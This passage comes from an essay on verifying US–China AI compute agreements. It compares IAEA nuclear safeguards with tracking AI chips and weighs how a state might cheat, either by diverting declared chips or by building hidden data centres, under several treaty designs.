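Other states also chose undeclared facilities. Libya gave up a secret enrichment program in 2003, and in 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely an undeclared reactor. This history doesn't show that AI cheaters will also prefer hidden sites, because these states had little weapon material in their declared facilities. Iraq's fuel was enough for one or two bombs, so a government that wanted an arsenal had to build something new. A state with a million declared chips could train one forbidden model after another without building new facilities.

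Inspectors checked the declared nuclear sites, but nobody yet monitors what chips compute. The nuclear cases are therefore better evidence of where states cheat when declared sites are well guarded than of where they would cheat without such monitoring.

### The Additional Protocol

Iraq embarrassed the inspectors because its declared nuclear material had been in order while its bomb program grew. The agency already had the authority to look further, since full safeguards agreements give it the right and the duty to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). But inspectors had mainly checked whether the declarations were correct.

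According to the IAEA timeline, the agency's board reaffirmed in 1992 that the agency must ensure that all nuclear material in such a state is under safeguards. The next year the agency started a program to strengthen its inspections. It could introduce some of the new measures immediately under existing agreements, including broader use of information from other sources. The others needed new legal powers, which each state would have to grant. These measures became the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997.

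A state that accepts the protocol has to report much more, including its uranium mines, its imports and exports of raw uranium, and the other buildings on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually on a day's notice, and take samples there. With those powers, they could have asked to see the other three quarters of the site at Tuwaitha.

About 136 states had an Additional Protocol in force by around 2021, according to the IAEA. But the protocol is voluntary, and the states that worried inspectors most could stay out. Iran stopped applying it in 2006, before most of the work at Fordow, and North Korea never accepted it. Inspectors could still demand a special inspection in a state without the protocol, but North Korea refused one in 1993.

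Neither case therefore tests the stronger system. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest version of each kind of nuclear verification has had no known major failure, and that these systems detected all of the few known attempts at serious violations. So few detections are weak evidence of reliability. A system that has caught three violations out of three could still have a true detection rate as low as 37 percent, since a system with that rate would catch all three about 5 percent of the time. The older system, built around declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

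### Where chips differ from uranium

Counting chips is probably easier than counting nuclear material. A chip is a solid object with a serial number, while uranium and plutonium pass through large plants as powders and liquids that inspectors have to measure. Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting for the work chips do has the same problem, because 1 percent of a million chips' work is enough for a forbidden training run, but tracking only where the chips are does not.

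Unlike nuclear work, computation leaves no physical residue. Dust at Yongbyon revealed work that North Korea had done up to three years earlier, but a chip that trained a forbidden model last month is physically the same as one that answered customers' questions. A verifier can find evidence of the training only if someone recorded it at the time, so compute accounting tries to create that record with hashed logs and network taps. Similarly, some nuclear plant operators send the IAEA time-stamped declarations that they can't withdraw, and inspectors check a random selection. But a nuclear inspector who distrusts the records can also measure the plutonium.

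**Ordinary AI business uses the dangerous material.** Most civilian reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which a state would need 3 to 12 months to turn into bomb parts. That delay gives inspectors time and lets them reserve their closest attention for the much smaller amounts of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. AI chips have no such division, so the whole fleet is comparable to weapon-grade material. The slow network connections that Scher and Thiergart propose would also create a delay, because a state would have to rebuild the network before it could train efficiently.

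**More chips make training faster.** A timeliness goal works for uranium because the time needed to make bomb parts depends mainly on the form of the material, but training time depends on how many chips the state uses. A 66-day run on 50,000 chips would overlap with at least two monthly inspections, but a state that diverted 110,000 chips would finish the same training within 30 days. With 200,000 chips it would need 17 days, and a monthly visit at a random time would have only a 57 percent chance of falling inside the run. Even if a visit did fall inside the run, the inspectors would need a way to tell what the chips were computing. Monthly visits would be much better for finding missing chips than for detecting forbidden training.

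In Iraq, inspectors removed all the known weapon-usable material and destroyed more than 50,000 square meters of buildings. They could not do the same with a finished AI model because the state would have copied it, so late detection is worth less for AI than for nuclear material.

The full safeguards system applies to states without nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers allow inspections only at selected facilities, as the IAEA notes. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement, have thus never accepted for their own nuclear industries the checks that AI researchers often cite as a model.

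Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, says AI researchers tend to confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. IAEA inspectors check that a country's civilian nuclear industry isn't used to make weapons, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check on each other's weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China would combine the hardest parts of both, because each rival would be inspecting the other's commercial industry. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, sees a deeper difference between the nuclear and AI cases. Some arms control rested on each side accepting that neither could win, and a state that expects a lasting advantage from advanced AI has less reason to accept that. He calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", which suggests that nuclear experience is more useful for designing inspections than for predicting whether states will agree to them.

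### The cases nobody knows about

A list of known cheaters leaves out any who were never caught, which can distort the comparison between the two routes. Suppose outsiders eventually discover 80 percent of undeclared plants but only 20 percent of plans to divert declared material. Four known hidden programs and one known diversion plan would then imply about five of each. Iraq's 1990 diversion plan suggests that this bias is real, since outsiders might never have learned of it without a defection.

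The list also leaves out governments that considered cheating and decided against it. The glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", and a record of violations can't show how many there would have been without inspections.

Finding no violations is also weak evidence that there are none. After years of searching Iraq with powers that no AI verifier is likely to have, inspectors warned that "no indication" of forbidden work did not mean there was none, according to FAS. The IAEA added that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors search a whole country for objects that are easy to hide.

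The record is probably missing few nuclear weapons programs. A successful program usually becomes known, because a state has to let others know about its bombs if it wants them to deter anyone, and seismographs around the world detect test explosions. A forbidden AI model has no equivalent of a test explosion, so a state could use one for years to write software or design better chips without giving outsiders any clear sign that it exists.

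## Where should the verifier put its effort?

Outsiders may never notice that a state has secretly trained a model, so the verifier has to catch the preparations or the training itself. It can't watch for diversion and for hidden data centers equally closely, and the terms of the agreement largely determine which matters more. Those terms also depend on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may be unable to reach an agreement unless someone can verify it. It also argues that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements, while others need major investment.

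### Four kinds of agreement

Most proposals follow one of four designs, and each leaves the cheater a different opening.

| Design | Route that stays most open | What inspectors must check | Legitimate use lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centers shut down | Hidden sites, or open breakout with the idle chips | That the sites are off and the chips are still there | Every service that runs in them |
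| Verified inference only | Diversion disguised as inference | Which model each chip runs, and that no work is missing from the log | All training, including small jobs for customers |
| Verified training under a limit | Diversion disguised as permitted training | The size and content of every training run | Training above the limit |
| Cap on the share of computing spent on research | Research under a false label, or on outside computers | What each job is for | Part of the research |

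A shutdown would be the easiest option for inspectors to check. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents draws about 70 MW when running and almost nothing when off, so one meter at the entrance can show the difference. Disguised training and false alarms would stop being problems. But the burden on users would be enormous, which is why David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty would be easier on them and more likely if better tools were closer to ready. The idle chips would also remain a danger, because a government could switch them back on within days. Some readers of *AI 2040* would remove that danger by destroying much of the world's stock of AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make them.

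An inference-only agreement lets AI services continue but bans all training. A hospital could use a chatbot but could not adapt it to its own records, since that takes a little extra training. The verifier needs the full accounting system described earlier, including the untested step of ruling out unlogged work. Ansari found that commercial technology already exists for 15 of his 20 mechanisms for governing inference, but these work only when the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too skilled.

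An agreement that permits training up to a limit burdens users much less, but it makes cheating easier to hide. Detecting training in a declared data center no longer proves a violation, so inspectors have to work out how large each run is and whether several permitted runs are parts of one forbidden run. The most complete draft of this kind is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which sets limits in FLOP and would enforce them by tracking chips and checking how their owners use them. According to the paper, the scheme would be technically sufficient today, but advances in AI would weaken it.

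Suppose, for example, that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After five years it would have fallen 32-fold, so the limit would have to drop from 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep forbidding the same models. A hidden site could then exceed that lower limit in 66 days with about 1,600 chips, which would draw only 2 MW. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, and the treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check on them.

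A cap on research, by contrast, limits speed without forbidding any particular model. Dean and Larsen estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think the delay is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

Cheating does much less damage under the cap than under a limit in FLOP. Suppose a state may spend 15 percent of its computing power on research and secretly spends 20. That gives it a third more computing power for research, which makes its research about 25 percent faster by Larsen's ratio, in which ten times the computing power gives six times the speed. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, secretly using the same 5 percent of a million-chip fleet would produce a forbidden model in 66 days.

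Deciding what counts as research is the harder part. Dean and Larsen expect some false disclosures to come from lying executives or from conspiracies the leadership doesn't know about, but they also expect staff to drift toward convenient labels without anyone lying.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses other versions. In one, companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power to permitted uses, and the government would adjust that share as it measured how capable the newest models were. Another would limit how capable the AI systems that companies use to automate research may be. Both would need trustworthy tests of models that companies keep to themselves, and the first would still need compute accounting.

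According to the United Nations brief, a verifier can check, now or in the near future, both the amount of computing power and how its owners allocate it. That seems right for the amount, but it is too optimistic about the split between training and inference, at least where a government is cheating, because reinforcement learning rollouts are themselves inference.

### How large a fleet to permit

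Any agreement short of a complete shutdown must also set how many chips may keep working. A large permitted fleet makes diversion easier to hide, because even a small percentage error in the accounts amounts to many chips. But a large fleet also makes a hidden project less important, because the permitted chips do so much more computing.

The table assumes that the verifier can account for 99 percent of declared work, which no one has yet shown to be possible. It compares what fits inside the remaining 1 percent with a hidden project of 100,000 chips. The last column uses Larsen's ratio and assumes that the open world spends the whole permitted fleet on research.

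| Permitted chips | Chips inside a 1% error | Days for those chips to pass 10²⁶ FLOP | How many times slower the hidden project does research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 331 | 6 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 33 | 36 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 3 | 216 |

If *F* is the number of permitted chips, *u* the share of their work that the verifier can't account for and *H* the number of hidden chips, the two routes offer the cheater equal computing power when

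*F* = *H* / *u*

With 100,000 hidden chips and an error of 1 percent, the two threats are equal when the state has 10 million permitted chips. If the permitted fleet is smaller than that, the hidden project is the larger threat, and if it is bigger, diversion is. With an error of 6 percent, the balance point falls to about 1.7 million.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2040*, made a related point when a reader asked why governments shouldn't dismantle the chip industry. He thought that might work as well as his own plan, or better. But he worried that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a large strategic advantage if everyone else had stopped, though it would gain little in the world of *AI 2040*. He imagined the project improving its algorithms by one or two orders of magnitude during the 2030s, while talks about restarting AI development dragged on.

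The first half of his remark holds up well. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents work on AI research, a thousand times as many as the hidden project has. By Larsen's ratio, the hidden project would be 216 times slower and would need 108 years to do what took the open world six months. Even at the low end of Larsen's interval, it would need about 21 years. Larsen's estimate was for a tenfold difference in compute, and these figures extend it to a thousandfold difference, but the hidden project would still be very slow even if they were wrong by a wide margin.

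The second half is less certain. Suppose a company with a million research chips makes its algorithms three times more efficient every year. A hidden project with a tenth as many chips would progress at about a sixth of that speed, so it would improve its algorithms about sixfold in ten years. Larsen's interval gives 4-fold to 23-fold, so Kokotajlo's lower figure of tenfold is plausible and his upper figure of a hundredfold looks too high. If the company's pace were tenfold a year, the hidden project would gain about 46-fold, well inside Kokotajlo's range.

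Chip wear would also slow the project. If a fifth of the chips failed every year, only about 11,000 would still work after ten years. Kokotajlo himself says it isn't obvious how such a situation would go.

His reassurance about the large fleet also has a weakness. Some critics of *AI 2040* worry that researchers could discover and publish a learning method so efficient that a modest number of chips would be enough to build a dangerous system. In that case, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would matter in either world.

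The hidden project becomes less important mostly because of open research, but a large fleet need not do any. Under an inference-only agreement with 10 million chips, a cheater could hide 100,000 chips' worth of training inside a 1 percent error, while no lawful research would be moving ahead of it. The lawful fleet would still matter, because its owners could run about a hundred times as many copies of existing models as the hidden site could. But its size would make the training easier to hide, and without lawful research the agreement would have much of the vulnerability of one with a small fleet.

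### The dispute over inference-only verification

*AI 2040* nevertheless proposes starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. Lui (2026) says in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* that interest in this order is growing among people who work on verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the verification technology company Amodo Design, also lists first among the claims worth proving that certain chips do only inference.

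The technical case for this order is that inference comes in small pieces. Anyone with a frozen copy of the model can reproduce an answer from its input, which is only about 2 MB even for a million tokens. Training on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much data. A cheater could cut the training into pieces as small as ordinary answers, but would then have to transfer the partly trained model from one piece to the next, which is 10 to 20 TB for a very large model. Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 that a verifier could check only these data sizes, without seeing the model or the text. If that works, it would remove much of the worry about exposing secrets.

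Training verification would probably take longer to develop than inference verification, and the world may not have much time. In the online discussion of Cankaya's system overview, one reply recommends starting with inference verification and auditing finished models until training verification is ready. But the audits would work only on models the state hands over.

Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on inference-only verification. Governments with only inference-only tools could verify a halt to training, but they would need training verification to check a milder agreement that let some training continue. Lui still thinks inference-only verification has some use, and she doesn't want researchers to rush into training verification, which she calls arguably more demanding.

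A cheater could also combine the two routes. In reinforcement learning with roughly Beam's proportions, a state could update the weights on 10,000 chips at a hidden site and produce the rollouts on 40,000 or more declared chips. The hidden site would need 14 MW instead of 70, and the declared chips would really be doing inference. To prevent this, the verifier must ensure that declared chips run only approved models and that nobody can load new weights onto them through the network connection that carries customers' requests.

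If these controls make training *s* times slower on the permitted chips, a cheater who diverted the whole fleet would get no more training from it than from *F*/*s* unrestricted chips. Once *F*/*s* is smaller than *H*, slowing the fleet further gains little, because the hidden chips are then the larger threat. The AI Futures Project's range for hidden chips was 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world total, so slowing training by a factor of 70 to 1,000 would be enough.

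Network limits alone may not achieve that. At 10 MB per second for each rack of chips, sending one full correction for a model with a trillion weights takes about 28 hours. But Covenant-72B was trained over slow links with corrections that were compressed 146-fold and sent only every 30 steps. With the same method and ten-second steps, a rack would compute for five minutes and then send for 46 minutes, making training about ten times slower than normal. Nobody knows whether the method works on thousands of racks at once.

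Erasing each rack's memory at regular intervals would make slow-link training much harder, because each erasure would delete any half-trained model stored there. An early test by Amodo Design took about 24 hours to provably erase a rack, and apparently left more than 100 TB untouched. Keeping storage drives out of the racks might cut the time to under an hour.

The disagreement is narrower than the title of Lui's post suggests. Inference is easier to check, so tools for verifying it will probably be ready first whatever anyone prefers. The practical choice is whether to fund training verification now or wait, and waiting looks like a mistake. If funding waits, the first agreement would be a complete ban on training, with growing commercial pressure to relabel training as inference and no tested replacement for the ban.

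### Chips before buildings

All four designs need a count of the chips, and Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of their report adds that many data centers do no AI training, and that watching only the largest ones would encourage cheaters to spread a training run over many small ones.

If a state moved 50,000 declared chips into 50 small buildings, each would draw about 1.4 MW, which is normal for a factory. Satellites would probably find none of the buildings. Random checks against the registry would work just as well, because they don't depend on where the chips went.

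A registry would also cover a growing share of the world's chips over time. Roughly a million existing frontier chips are hard to trace, if Koopmanschap and Barten are right. If the world's stock reaches 200 million by 2029, as it does in *AI 2040*, that million would be only 0.5 percent of it. Delaying the registry would add to the number of unrecorded chips that a state could later hide. A few governments could start the registry before any treaty exists. For these reasons it should come first, even though it does nothing about diversion.

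Counting chips also has limits. Ordinary processors and gaming chips are mostly too weak to need tracking now, but MIRI expects that states will have to widen the definition of an AI chip as algorithms improve. At some point the registry would have to include chips that millions of people own.

MIRI would also like chips that can only do inference. Some companies already sell chips specialized for inference, and these would probably be inefficient at pretraining, but a determined state might pretrain on them anyway. The chips MIRI wants would have to be designed to prevent training. If they worked, diversion would stop being a problem wherever they were installed, except that a state could still use them to generate rollouts and synthetic data. Replacing a large fleet with them would take years.

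### What inspectors would see

Better monitoring of declared sites means letting a rival look further into commercial businesses. The most intrusive proposal, which AI Frontiers calls Whole-Lab Inspection, is also the quickest to set up. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. The article argues that new privacy-preserving technology would be useful but isn't necessary for a slowdown.

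That is probably true for detection. But American companies would be showing their code to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies to American officials, and a government could accept the agreement mainly to get that access. The alternative is Cankaya's design, which uses hashes and a sealed room. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, cryptographic proofs could eventually replace the room.

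Physical isolation would give companies little reason to worry about leaks of their model weights, but they would still have to worry about leaks of their ideas. Cankaya estimates that isolation could limit hidden leaks to some kilobits per second, at less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. At one kilobit per second, a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years to leak, while a 10 KB description of a new training method would take 80 seconds.

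Customers' privacy depends on how many requests the verifier samples. If a service answers 100 million requests a day and the verifier checks 300, each request has a 3 in a million chance of being picked. That risk is negligible for one person, but a hospital that sends 10,000 requests a day has about a 60 percent chance of having at least one picked in a month. Under Cankaya's design, the text of those requests would stay in the sealed room. If human inspectors had access to the records instead, they might read it.

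An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defense and foreign policy, argues that these problems make each other worse. Its test case is a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. Each added assurance may expose something of strategic value, but limiting that exposure leaves doubt about compliance. Better analysis software helps the verifier detect cheating but also infer things it has no right to know. Domestic opponents can then use the remaining doubt to demand more inspection.

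Military use is the hardest case. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to any rule on AI in devices such as weapons. Governments are unlikely to let a rival recompute their armed forces' work, and even a power meter could reveal when those forces were unusually busy. But exempting military use could leave a larger gap than any error in the accounts. If 2 percent of a million chips were exempt, a state could use those 20,000 chips to pass the 10²⁶ cap in about 165 days without breaking any inspection rule.

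A compromise would be to count the exempt chips but not inspect their work, allow no more than 5,000 in one cluster, and require slow links between clusters. A single cluster of that size would need about 660 days to pass the cap. The compromise would be less intrusive, but inspectors would still have to enter military sites to check the links.

### How much certainty to ask for

Panda warns AI researchers against planning verification around the worst case. Governments find it harder to dismiss their worst fears when the stakes are higher. American planners, for instance, never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. Such uncertainty can lead to costly decisions. Panda thinks the equivalent fears in AI are a superintelligence escaping control and a rival crossing some threshold first.

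Much of the work on AI verification, including Cankaya's design, assumes the worst case. That is a sensible standard for equipment that has to last for decades, but verification shouldn't wait until equipment meets it. By the earlier calculations, a verifier may deter a cheater by catching a third to a half of attempts, and there would be no deterrence while it waited for better equipment.

The warning applies only partly to AI, because one missed violation may be enough to cause the harm that the agreement is meant to prevent. Governments can allow for this by setting the limit well below the level they fear. If they think models become dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP and forbid anything above 10²⁶, a state that diverts 50,000 chips passes the limit after 66 days but needs about 660 to reach the dangerous level. The verifier then has ten times as long to notice, without extra sensors. The drawback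 is that honest developers can't train models between the two levels either.

Panda also thinks the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and expects the same for AI. Past treaties have ranged from very intrusive inspection, as in the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, to entirely remote monitoring, as in the network that detects nuclear tests. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) use past cooperation to assess what the two countries might accept. What they will accept may determine the order of the verifier's work as much as any calculation does, since a government could accept a chip count and a power meter years before it accepts recomputation.

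Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, expects the technology for monitoring declared data centers to take one or two years to prepare. During that time, the verifier should put most of its effort into declared sites, because a state can start diverting chips on the first day and a hidden site takes much longer to build. The verifier would depend on resident inspectors, interviews, rewards for whistleblowers and simple meters, all of which are useful under any of the four designs.

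Once the verifier can account for 90 percent of the declared work, a state with a million declared chips and 100,000 hidden ones would get as much computing power from the hidden chips as from diverting declared ones. Beyond that point, money is better spent searching for hidden sites than tightening the accounts. The hidden chips could still train a model past the cap in 33 days, so an agreement that forbids even one such model needs the search to begin well before then.
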